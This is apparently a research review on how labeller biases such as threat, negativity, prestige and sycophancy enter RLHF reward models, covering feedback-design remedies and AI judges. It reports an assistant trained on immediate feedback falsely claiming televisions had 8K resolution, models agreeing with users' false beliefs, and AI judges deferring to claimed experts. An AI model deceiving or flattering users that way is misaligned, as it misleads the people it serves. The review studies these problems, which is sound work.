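Generated labels can show how strongly each route could affect the reward, but not how strongly it does in practice. To measure the actual effect, the researchers would need to use real labellers' choices instead of generated ones, measure those labellers' preference for warnings separately on matched pairs, and count how often warnings appear in the better answer in ordinary preference data.

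The last step would be to train both copies of the language model against each kind of reward model. If the copy whose pretraining included alarming text gives more warnings whichever reward model is used, pretraining also affects the chatbot directly, and better labels alone would not remove that effect.

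## When is a transmission bias an error rather than a preference to respect?

A labeller who favours warnings may be wrong about the danger, or may mind it more than other people do. Only the false belief is clearly a mistake, and labels alone don't reveal which explains the preference. Anyone who wants to correct a bias therefore has to choose a standard of error and assume something about how people's choices relate to what they want.

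### Three standards

Engineers could count a label as an error if it favours the less accurate answer, if the labeller would take it back after learning the facts and thinking it over, or if it leaves the user worse off in the end.

Suppose a labeller makes three choices. A climber asks about a ridge where the forecast gives a 10% chance of a thunderstorm, and the labeller prefers an answer that says a storm is "likely" over one that gives the figure. Burglaries in a town rise from 100 to 104, and the labeller prefers a news summary that reports a "surge". Two answers make the same correct medical claim and each cites a supporting study, but the labeller prefers the one whose study appeared in a famous journal.

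| Choice | Accuracy | Labeller's view after reflection | User's later benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storm is "likely" | error | may stand, to keep the climber safe | not an error if it keeps the climber off the ridge |
| Burglaries "surge" | error | probably withdrawn | usually an error, because the reader worries for nothing |
| The famous journal | no error | could go either way | depends on what the user needs it for |

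Accuracy and benefit conflict most clearly in the storm example. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, apply a version of the smoke-detector argument to biases in general. If getting caught in a thunderstorm is more than ten times as bad as losing a day's climbing, a 10% chance of one is reason enough to stay down. A climber who would ignore a 10% risk is therefore better off with an exaggerated warning. That benefit may not last, because nine out of ten such warnings will be followed by a day without a storm, and the climber may stop listening. An answer that gave the figure and advised staying down would be both accurate and beneficial, so the conflict comes partly from the choice of answers available.

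Both answers in the journal example are correct, so accuracy can't settle whether preferring the famous journal is an error. The labeller might defend the choice by saying that famous journals check papers more strictly, or feel that fame shouldn't have counted. A user who has to persuade a sceptical doctor would benefit from the famous name.

Benefit also depends on when someone measures it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns that a health assistant could learn to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. But people's later views aren't always the better guide. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economics paper, suggests judging welfare by a person's earlier preferences if temptation caused the change, and by their later preferences if illness or parenthood caused it.

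If labels are judged by their results, a correct comparison can count as a mistake. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a labeller who compares two drives, a short one along a cliff edge and a longer one well away from it. The short drive is better if the trained car can copy it perfectly. If the car can't, a label favouring the short drive may lead it to drive off the cliff. They conclude that the ideal labels are those that lead to the best trained system, and that labellers therefore need accurate beliefs about what the system can do. They also found that changing people's beliefs about the system's abilities changed their preferences. So a labeller who picks a cautious answer about soap may doubt the abilities of chatbots rather than believe something false about soap.

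Reflection seems the most respectful standard, but its outcome can depend on who presents the arguments. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment by Slovic and Tversky on a pair of gambles where people disagree about which choice is rational. When the experimenters argued for one answer, some participants changed their minds about what was rational.

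### Why choices alone can't settle it

Suppose 4% of people who use a soap every day get a rash. One answer advises against daily use and the other recommends it. Let q be the chance of a rash that a labeller believes in, H the harm a rash does, w the extra weight the labeller gives to harm, and c the cost of giving up the soap. The cautious answer's lead in score is:

d = w × q × H − c

Ana knows that the chance of harm is 4% but dislikes risk, so she gives harm three times the usual weight. Ben gives harm the usual weight but thinks the chance is 12%. If H is 25 and c is 2, d is 1 for both of them, because 3 × 0.04 = 1 × 0.12. By the sigmoid formula, each chooses the cautious answer 73% of the time. Someone with Ben's values and Ana's knowledge would have a d of −1 and choose it 27% of the time.

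More labels of this kind don't help tell an error from a preference. Suppose Ana weighs every harm three times as heavily as she otherwise would, and Ben thinks every harm is three times as likely as it is. They give the same answer to every question where the true risk is below one in three. Above that, Ben can't triple the risk, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Questions about likely but minor harms, such as dry skin, could then separate them, but only if researchers already knew that Ben's error and Ana's dislike took exactly this form.

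Economists have the same difficulty when they study insurance and investment. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, explain that in the standard theory, people's attitudes to risk can differ because they value money differently or because they hold different beliefs. The evolutionary account of threat bias could likewise describe cautious actions or false beliefs, and *The subtleties of error management* criticises existing versions for being vague about which. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, found in a model that beliefs often evolve in the correct direction unless the cognitive bias is strong. Showing that threat bias evolved therefore wouldn't show that labellers misjudge danger.

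Armstrong and Mindermann prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π:

p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore what the person wants and always produce the observed behaviour. Ben might want nothing and choose warnings out of fixed habit, he might be perfectly rational and want exactly what he chooses, or he might want the opposite and be perfectly bad at getting it. All three explanations predict every label he will ever give.

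Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and show that this doesn't help. The three odd explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour, while a sensible one must also specify the strength of each bias. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't be used even to distinguish what Ben wants from the exact opposite. The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are longer.

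Nobody would suggest that Ben wants a rash. People routinely rule out such explanations, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what others want and how they make mistakes. These assumptions help much less with Ana and Ben, because both are ordinary people.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a narrower result that doesn't rely on odd explanations. They model a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and who sometimes misreads the result. Suppose an option works 40% of the time and the user mistakes half of its failures for successes. The option seems to the user to work 70% of the time, so the user behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose option does work 70% of the time. Anyone who sees only the actions can only guess which user they are watching.

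### Adding assumptions or evidence

One reply is to assume a particular model of human error and use it to infer what people want from their choices. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. A system that treats the choices as rational, apart from random slips, would conclude that this person wants to smoke. Evans and colleagues instead allow for false beliefs and for temptation, which they model by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how strongly the person discounts delayed rewards. If k is 1 and delays are measured in days, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

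One test of the model involved a person who ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, taking a long route to the café that avoided the doughnuts. The model gave a 59% probability that this person really preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. A model that didn't account for temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. This is modest support, since the judges were almost evenly split and might be wrong themselves. In a related experiment, people often explained a single walk by a false belief instead of temptation, such as not knowing that a noodle shop was closed.

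Assuming the wrong error can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student was too optimistic about how long the work would take. A system that instead assumes the student is short-sighted might infer that they enjoy writing late at night, and delete the draft so they can write it again.

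Researchers disagree about how much small mistakes in the model of human behavior matter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild ones can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct such cases, but show that under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. A bias that researchers understand can also be useful for inferring what people want. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of what they want, while an optimist risks falling in to reach the larger reward, which reveals where it is.

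Researchers could also learn the error from tasks where they already know what people want. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated agents that moved around a grid to collect rewards. Some agents were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident, and some also acted partly at random. The table shows the average share of the available reward that a system could collect after inferring what each of 12 kinds of agent wanted.

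| Assumption about the agent | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Rational with random slips | 79.7% |
| Bias learned from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Bias learned without known goals, starting from near-rationality | 86.4% |
| Bias learned without known goals or that starting point | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. The learned methods also lost some performance because they relied on a neural network that planned imprecisely. For a perfectly rational agent, the method with known goals collected 86.9%, compared with 98.1% for exact planning. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

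The approach assumes that people make the same error in similar tasks. Researchers might find that labellers overestimate the probability of storms and plane crashes by a factor of three, since the true figures are known, and then divide by three when interpreting labels about soap. That would correct Ben's error. But if labellers exaggerate only dramatic dangers and, like Ana, dislike rashes, the researchers would misread a real 73% preference as 27%.

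The most direct way to tell an error from a preference is to collect evidence other than choices. Ana and Ben give the same labels, but when asked how many users get a rash, Ana says 4% and Ben says 12%. If both then see the true figure and choose again, Ben should change his mind and Ana shouldn't. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues draw this kind of distinction for investors in *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting*. They conclude that choices that might look like mistakes reflected preferences rather than a poor grasp of probability or limited financial knowledge.

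This assumes that people's stated beliefs and reasons are the ones behind their choices. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people compared texts and the researcher secretly swapped some of their preferences. Participants missed 91% of the swaps. People who don't notice that a recorded choice isn't theirs may not reliably know why they made the real one. If Ben explains his choice by saying he would rather be safe, engineers may respect a value he doesn't hold and leave his false belief in the data.

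Ben would also pass a consistency check, as would any labeller with a steady bias. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* adds that a genuine preference should predict what people do. But someone who has believed the 12% figure for years would pass this test too, because they will also avoid the soap at home.

Changing what people experience can reveal some errors that asking them questions would miss. Biechy and colleagues prove that making an option fail several times in a row can expose confirmation bias, a tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased user who is already confident in it keeps choosing it. But the test can miss a bias that doesn't depend on beliefs. For example, someone who overlooks some successes but notices every failure would respond just as an unbiased user does.

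### Whose judgement?

Some people would object to correcting these biases at all. If most people, knowing the facts, want a chatbot that errs towards warning them, a company that trains this out has replaced their attitude to risk with its own. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and argue that any division of behaviour into values and errors reflects the culture and personality of whoever makes it, which would include the company. They also warn that a machine built to serve people's "true" preferences could often do better by overriding their choices, and that the case for doing so would be stronger the less rational it rated them.

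Developers' own definitions can encourage this. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. That definition is practical for its purpose of classifying severe risks, but it would be a poor test of whether the public's taste for warnings is a mistake.

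In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) propose giving less weight to labels that seem biased. They acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has shown that people are less rational. Their main example is a question where most people judge a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is logically impossible. The reply works well for questions like that and for Ben's 12%, but it doesn't cover Ana, because no experiment can show that a rash matters less than she thinks it does.

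But leaving the labels alone isn't neutral, because the company chose the labellers, the guidelines and the answers they compare, and training can enlarge the resulting preference. In the earlier worked example, a 55% preference for warnings doubled the share of answers that contained one. A labeller who slightly prefers a warning when two answers are otherwise equal hasn't asked for warnings twice as often, so a company could limit the increase without deciding that the labeller was wrong.

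## Which ways of asking for feedback could correct the biases?

The most promising designs let labellers check a claim, or see the consequences of acting on it, before they judge an answer. There is little evidence for these designs. Researchers have tested showing people simulated outcomes before they judge, and training people to judge by a rule, but neither test measured a preference for bad news, danger or prestige. Most other designs are proposals based on experiments with different tasks.

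An elicitation design is the choice of question, display, labellers and timing for collecting feedback. Lambert calls the interface "more of an art than a science", because few people have studied how small changes affect users. For example, people may think a model is less intelligent if it replies too quickly.

A better way of asking for feedback can correct some errors without overruling anyone's values, for example by telling labellers the true risk and letting them decide how much it matters.

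### Asking which answer is worse

Christian and colleagues suspect that asking only which answer is better makes reward models less sensitive to harmful content. The obvious remedy is to also ask which answer is worse, but they don't describe or test a way to do this.

When there are only two answers, also asking which is worse adds information only if people weigh strengths and faults differently when they reject. Otherwise, anyone who thinks A is better should think B is worse. Christian and colleagues give the example of two holidays, one beautiful but expensive and far away, the other a modest local trip. People tend to pick the first both when asked which they prefer and when asked which to cancel.

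The idea goes back to experiments that the psychologist Eldar Shafir published in 1993. In one, 170 people imagined deciding which of two divorcing parents should have custody of a child. One parent was average in every way. The other had a high income and a very close relationship with the child, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. Of those asked which parent to award custody to, 64% chose the second parent. Of those asked which parent to deny custody to, 55% also chose the second parent. If awarding custody to one parent were treated the same as denying it to the other, the two figures would add up to 100%, but they added up to 119%. Shafir proposed that people look for strengths when they choose and for faults when they reject.

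Large replications did not confirm this. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) gave the custody problem to 7,901 people. 45.5% awarded custody to the second parent and 47.6% denied it, a total of 93%, so the small effect ran in the opposite direction. *Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021) repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 online workers. For the seven problems with two options, the table shows the sum of the percentages who chose and who rejected the option with stronger good and bad points.

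| Problem | Shafir's total | Replication total |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of a child | 119% | 101.8% |
| Holiday | 115% | 95.8% |
| University course | 110% | 95.1% |
| First lottery | 125% | 113.0% |
| Second lottery | 117% | 118.6% |
| Ice cream | 117% | 103.3% |
| Election candidate | 113% | 80.2% |

Only the two lotteries clearly repeated the original result. The candidate problem reversed it, as did an eighth problem with three lotteries. The holiday problem, which matches Christian and colleagues' example, showed no clear effect.

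Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, reply that the materials had aged. People saw "lots of work-related travel" as a serious drawback in the late 1980s, as neutral in 2017 and as a drawback again in 2022. The average parent had also come to look rather good. Shafir and Cheek had people rate a list of traits and used the ratings to write two new custody problems, which produced totals of 128% with 552 people and 119% with 564. So the effect can appear when researchers choose the options carefully, but that is little help to a company collecting labels, which can't pretest every pair of answers.

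Rejecting may also be harder than choosing. Ganzach (2025), in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, shows how this could produce the same pattern. Suppose 70% of people prefer A and choose accurately, but the reject question confuses some of them, so that only 60% appear to prefer A when asked to reject. Then 70% choose A and 40% reject it, which adds up to 110% instead of 100%, even though nobody has weighed strengths and faults differently.

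Noise alone can't easily explain the result of the first of Shafir and Cheek's new problems, though. In that problem, 71% awarded custody to the parent with stronger good and bad points. Confusion could move that preference towards an even split but not reverse it. At most half should therefore have denied custody to the same parent, but 57% did.

Asking labellers which option to reject would probably make their labels noisier. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 70% preference means a score difference of 0.85, but the 60% produced by the reject question means a difference of only 0.41. Ganzach suspects that online workers put less effort into the task than Shafir's Princeton students did, and many labellers work in conditions more like the online workers'. Asking both the choose and reject questions about every pair would also roughly double the number of judgements.

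This design also doesn't clearly target negativity or threat bias. Shafir's theory concerns the faults of an option, but a warning about soap may be a strength of the answer even though it is bad news for the user. A small trial would be worthwhile, but the evidence doesn't justify changing the standard question.

### Hiding sources, then checking them

To reduce prestige bias, a company could hide citations, job titles and the names of institutions until the labeller has made a first judgement. The labeller would then see the sources, open them and revise the judgement if necessary. For example, if one answer about soap cites a Harvard dermatologist and the other cites a dermatologist at a small clinic, the labeller would at first see only "a dermatologist" in both answers.

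The case for the second step is stronger than for the first. The public rewarded irrelevant citations, while researchers penalised bad ones, which suggests that checking matters. Famous names made no detectable difference to which quotations people chose, so hiding names may achieve little. Hiding them also doesn't remove a confident tone.

Checking every source is slow, so labellers could check a few at random. If an answer cites 12 papers and three don't support the claims attached to them, checking two finds at least one bad citation 45% of the time. Checking four raises this to 75%.

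Labellers may be reluctant to change a first judgement once they have recorded it. Giving the second step to somebody else would avoid this but require another reader. Hiding the sources also makes a well-researched answer look like an unsupported assertion, so the first judgement should count only as a rating of the explanation's quality. A company could test whether the procedure works by showing the sources from the start to a random half of its labellers and comparing the results.

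### Splitting the question

In Boyer and Parren's experiments, a warning made its writer seem more competent but less pleasant. A labeller who has to choose the better answer must combine these impressions, and nobody can later tell how they were weighed. Separate ratings of accuracy, usefulness and tone would show whether labellers prefer a warning because it is correct or because it makes the writer look careful.

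Asking separate questions doesn't guarantee that people will judge each quality independently. In Hosking and colleagues' study, tone and relevance affected even the number of errors crowdworkers counted. Having one person check only the facts and another judge only the tone should help, because the fact-checker would have no reason to form an overall impression. But splitting the same budget across three questions gives each a third of the judgements, which increases its margin of error by about 70%.

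Somebody then has to decide how much each quality counts. That decision is at least visible, whereas labellers who give an overall preference each make it privately. The company would also have to change how it trains. Lambert notes that common practice is to train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information.

Written criteria go further by replacing impressions with questions that have definite answers. The form could ask whether each answer about soap gives the share of users who get a rash and says what to do about it, rather than which answer is more helpful. This should weaken threat bias, because a frightening sentence doesn't raise an answer's score unless it meets a criterion. But badly written criteria could create the bias. "Mentions possible risks" rewards a warning about any risk, however remote, so "mentions the risks that matter for this user" would be better.

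Clear criteria also reduce differences in how people read a word such as "helpful". Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating questions won't reveal these differences, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" gives consistent answers. To find them, researchers have to ask several questions about the same quality, or ask labellers what they took the word to mean.

An easier change is to let labellers declare a tie, so that people with no real preference don't have to choose. Suppose 100 labellers compare two answers, one of which includes a warning. Of these, 40 have a real preference and split evenly, while the other 60 have none and pick the answer with the warning 60% of the time. That answer gets 56 votes. If those 60 declare a tie, the remaining votes split 20 to 20.

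Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the pattern of answers, so people do use such options. But labellers in a hurry may overuse them to avoid difficult comparisons, which are often the ones engineers most need.

### Choosing who judges

Experts can check a claim against what they know, so they should depend less on citations and tone. Researchers' votes on scientific answers are indirect evidence for this. But experts can also be swayed more by prestige than laypeople are, as they were by the Museum of Modern Art's name.

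Experts are also scarce. According to Lambert, companies that want expert labels in subjects such as mathematics or coding have to book the experts weeks ahead. Experts may also overlook how an answer affects ordinary readers. A dermatologist, for example, may not notice that an answer would confuse or frighten them. It would make sense to have experts judge accuracy and people like the intended users judge clarity and usefulness.

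Developers could also have one person write a prompt and another judge the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this would make the AI less likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Someone who thinks muscle can turn into fat will probably write a prompt that assumes it, then prefer the answer that confirms it. An independent labeller may not share the mistake.

The benefit of using independent labellers instead of the prompt writers depends on how common the prompt writers' belief is. Suppose people who hold the belief choose the answer that agrees with it 70% of the time, and others choose it 40% of the time. If the prompt writers do the labelling, the agreeing answer wins 70% of comparisons. If independent labellers do it and a quarter of them share the belief, the agreeing answer wins 47.5%, so the reward would slightly favour correcting the belief. If 80% of them share it,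 the agreeing answer still wins 64%.

Shapira and colleagues didn't test the conjecture, and they describe a second cause of agreement that separation might not remove. A labeller who doesn't share the user's belief may still reward a supportive answer out of sympathy. An experiment could measure how much separation helps by having the people who wrote the prompts and other people rate the same answers.

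The main drawback of having a second person choose each answer arises in long conversations. Lambert explains that the next prompt has to respond to the answer just chosen, so bringing in someone else isn't practical in real time. Independent labellers also have to guess what the user wanted, and may reward a generic answer over one that met a need they didn't know about.

### Judging after the outcome

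A labeller who judges an answer immediately has to predict whether it will help, and the answer itself can distort that prediction. A shopping assistant that exaggerates a television's features will please the customer until the television arrives. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) therefore simulates what the user does next and the consequences, and collects feedback only afterwards.

A language model produces the simulated outcome. It can do this without seeing the conversation, so the assistant gains nothing by making its advice sound better than it is. The simulation may still be wrong, but the assistant can't bias it in its own favour.

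Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about courses. In the shopping task, the assistant could see the features of three products, but the customer couldn't. The outcome scored 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product they bought lacked the feature they needed. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $800 and the customer pays $1,000 for another suitable one, the score is 0.8.

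When the researchers trained an assistant on immediate feedback, its satisfaction ratings rose while the customers' outcomes got worse, eventually averaging below zero. When they trained an assistant on feedback given after the simulated outcome, both improved. In one example, none of the three televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. The assistant trained on immediate feedback said that two did, while the other assistant said that none did.

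This is good evidence that the timing of feedback can change what a model learns. But a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, both simulated the outcomes and supplied the training judgements. Liang and colleagues also tested their method in an online study with people, where it improved both outcomes and satisfaction. That study is evidence that the trained assistant serves users better, but it doesn't show that human labellers would use simulated outcomes as the AI judge did.

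The method is harder to apply to warnings, because people who follow a warning don't find out whether it was needed. Someone who gives up a soap never learns whether it would have caused a rash, whereas someone who buys the wrong television soon notices the mistake. The simulation would have to show both what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Liang and colleagues compared limited information about the outcome, which is closer to real life, with full information. Warnings would probably need something like full information.

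Rare dangers create the opposite problem. If 4% of users get a rash, 24 out of 25 simulated users will be fine, and a labeller who sees only one simulated user may conclude that the warning was pointless. Showing 100 users would solve this for the rash. But if a fatal reaction affects one user in 10,000, a set of 100 simulated users would include a case only about 1% of the time. Unless labellers also see the true probabilities, the method could therefore lead to too few warnings instead of too many.

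The simulator could also have its own biases. If it learned from alarming articles about soap, it may overestimate how many users get a rash. Keeping it separate from the conversation would not correct this, and building a reliable simulator for each subject would be expensive.

### Teaching people how to judge

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to change how people express their preferences without changing what they want. Participants compared short routes taken by a vehicle in a simple game. Each move subtracted a point, each coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50.

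People can sensibly compare two routes in at least two ways: by the points earned so far or by how good the decisions were. Suppose a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin. One vehicle makes three moves away from the goal and collects a coin each time, while another makes three moves straight towards it. The first has 0 points and the second has −3, but the first needs three more moves just to get back to where it started, so it will finish three points behind. A person who adds up the points so far prefers the first route, while a person who looks for the best decisions prefers the second. An algorithm that assumes a person is using one rule when they are using the other will misread their choice.

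Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to follow a particular rule. They showed some participants the relevant calculation for each route, trained others to apply the rule, and changed only the wording of the question for a third group. The calculations and the training both brought choices close to the intended rule, whichever it was. Rewording helped only for some rules in some settings. In a follow-up, people trained in one game had to apply their rule in a new one, and the training no longer worked for one of the rules. The researchers suspect the task was too tiring.

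The results may not carry over directly to chatbots, since the rules differ mainly when there is a sequence of decisions to judge. Still, a similar approach could target false beliefs about danger. Labellers could see that 4% of users get a rash, then practise weighing that chance against what they would lose by giving up the soap. The researchers knew how many points everything in the game was worth, but nobody can look up how much a rash should matter to a labeller. The training should therefore supply the probability and let labellers decide how much a rash matters.

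Training labellers may add only a moderate cost. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the first weeks partly spent on calibration, and labellers could be trained then. But the training could also teach them which answer their employer wants. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their judgements because they believed they were teaching an AI system, sometimes going against their own views to teach it a norm. A labeller who has just finished a course on needless warnings might start rejecting useful ones.

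### Measuring each labeller's tilt

A company can check whether any of these changes works by mixing matched pairs, such as the ones about soap and rashes, into ordinary labelling. If a labeller picks the harm-stressing answer in k of n pairs, the labeller's tilt and its 95% margin of error are roughly:

tilt = log(k / (n − k))

margin = 1.96 × √(1/k + 1/(n − k))

Suppose 40 labellers each judge 25 such pairs, and one of them, Carla, picks the harm-stressing answer 17 times. Her estimated tilt is log(17/8), or 0.75, with a margin of error of 0.84. Her true tilt could plausibly be anywhere from −0.09 to 1.59, so she may have none. Even if none of the 40 had a tilt, about two would pick the harm-stressing answer 17 times or more by chance. If Carla had picked the harm-stressing answer in 68 of 100 pairs, the margin would be 0.42 and the range 0.33 to 1.17.

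The group's tilt is much easier to measure. If the 40 labellers together pick the harm-stressing answer 570 times out of 1,000, the tilt is 0.28 with a margin of 0.13. That margin assumes the choices are independent, but choices by the same person tend to be alike. If the correlation between one person's choices is 0.04, the 1,000 choices give about as much information as 510 independent ones, and the margin grows to 0.18. The group's tilt is therefore probably between 0.1 and 0.46.

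A better estimate for Carla combines both results. Suppose the labellers' true tilts have a standard deviation of 0.4, which is a variance of 0.16. The variance of Carla's own estimate is 0.18, so her result gets a weight of 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.18), or 0.47. Her combined estimate is 0.28 + 0.47 × (0.75 − 0.28), which is 0.50.

Dismissing Carla on this evidence would be a mistake, because the estimate is uncertain and her tilt may be a reasonable dislike of risk. Comparing designs is a better use of the pairs. To detect a fall from 57% to 53% with reasonable confidence, a company would need about 2,400 choices under each design, or more if labellers differ a lot.

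By Lambert's figures, a smaller contract costs about $500,000, so using 5% of the labels for this purpose would cost about $25,000. Labellers may notice pairs that differ in a single sentence and judge them with unusual care. The result also applies only to the kinds of pairs that researchers write. Shapira and colleagues' measure of bias, B, averages over the answers a model would produce, so a company should build its pairs from answers from the model.

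Besides repeating questions, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rewording them to find preferences that depend on the wording, and randomising the order of answers to find people who choose carelessly. Lambert adds that the opening of an answer can influence the choice too much, so the warning should come first in half the pairs and later in the other half.

Removing everyone who fails such checks has a drawback, since it made the verdicts on harm stricter in the PluriHarms data. Rewarding agreement between labellers could favour stereotypes. Seeded pairs would give employers another way to check quality.

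### Checking for strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that labellers under strain prefer emotionally validating answers, and they propose an audit to check for this. The preference could come and go in the same person. The strain might come from comparing answers or from other work, since the same people may also review violent or abusive material. Most public evidence of psychological harm concerns people who review such material, and much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers.

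A company would need to know what each person had recently read, how long they had worked and whether they had taken breaks. Preference datasets often include the time of each label but rarely any of this information. Outsiders can examine only the finished model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest measuring how early and how strongly its answers validate the user's feelings before offering advice. Ordinary measures of positive tone would not distinguish a measured reply from an instantly validating one.

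The framework includes five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no results yet. Finding the pattern in a model wouldn't show that strained labellers caused it, because politeness guidelines could produce the same pattern. A more direct test would give labellers seeded pairs before and after distressing work. With 50 pairs each time, the margin of error for one person's change would be about 20 percentage points. With 100 people, the margin for the average change would be about 2 points, if the choices were independent.

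Recording workers' emotional state would be intrusive, and they might hide distress if admitting it meant losing shifts. Shorter sessions and regular breaks would reduce strain without identifying anyone, and would be worth paying for even if they did not change the labels.

| Bias or problem | Design | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and negativity, from false beliefs | show the true figures and train labellers to use them | moderate in a driving game, untested on warnings |
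| Threat, from needless caution | judge after simulated outcomes | good for exaggerated product claims with an AI judge, untested on warnings |
| Any bias when preferences are weak | allow ties | indirect, from surveys |
| Prestige and signs of expertise | hide sources, then check them | indirect, and stronger for checking than for hiding |
| Prestige and signs of expertise | recruit experts | indirect and mixed |
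| Confident tone, or warnings that merely look competent | separate questions or written criteria | mixed for separate questions, a proposal for criteria |
| Typicality | ask separately about usefulness and enjoyment | a proposal |
| Stereotype consistency | stop rewarding agreement between labellers | a proposal |
| Agreement with the user | separate prompt writers from labellers | an untested conjecture |
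| Poor sensitivity to bad answers | ask which answer is worse | disputed, with mostly failed replications |
| Effects of strain | audit working conditions and give regular breaks | a hypothesis without results |
| Any steady tilt | seed matched pairs | sound as a measurement, but corrects nothing by itself |

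## Can AI judges or adjusted rewards remove the biases?

AI judges and adjusted rewards probably can't remove the biases on their own. Signs of expertise sway AI judges too, although the better ones seem to resist fake citations fairly well. Engineers can adjust a reward to weaken a bias they know about, but the model may then learn to exploit a different one. Most of the evidence concerns prestige, familiar text, length and flattery, and nobody appears to have run the same tests on warnings or bad news.

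### How far have AI judges replaced people?

An AI judge is a language model that compares or scores answers in place of a human labeller. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, say AI judges are widely used to test models and supply rewards, because human judgements are expensive and hard to collect in large numbers. They don't report what share of labels AI now supplies.

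Some training needs no judge. OLMo-2, one of the model families that Nik Khah and Bahreini followed, has a final training stage that rewards checkable answers. Such checks leave little room for a preference for bad news, but a person or an AI judge still has to decide whether an answer about soap needs a warning. AI judges learn from human text, and often from human preference data, so they could repeat the preferences they were meant to avoid.

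### Does it matter to a model who gave the answer?

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four language models 900 yes-or-no questions. Some prompts added that up to nine others had all given the same answer, which was right half the time, and the researchers varied who these others supposedly were. The table shows how often the models went along with nine others who were wrong.

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other language models |
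|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Nine friends had about as much influence as nine language models. Without any advice, the tested models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong. Wrong answers from experts raised that rate substantially, while those from other models had little effect.

In a second experiment, the models saw conflicting answers from a person and another language model. They rarely changed their original answers, but when they did, they moved towards a human expert 81% to 95% of the time. When the person was a friend, they more often moved towards the other language model.

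Following nine experts could be a reasonable inference instead of prestige bias. The models had no information showing that these experts were right only half the time, and real experts usually do better. Following them is harder to defend on the reading questions, because the prompt included the passage needed to answer them.

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, varied the rank of a single adviser. Without advice, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of one set of medical exam questions correctly. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong option and by 35.6 points when a board-certified physician did. The physician's wrong advice also made the model more confident. But the physician's correct advice raised accuracy by 38.1 points, so the physician's advice would raise accuracy overall if it was right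 more than about 48% of the time.

Some of the other results are hard to interpret. Mammen and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to each answer letter, without letting the models work through the problems first. One model did better at algebra with a professor's wrong hint than with no hint, which suggests its score without hints was a poor measure of its ability.

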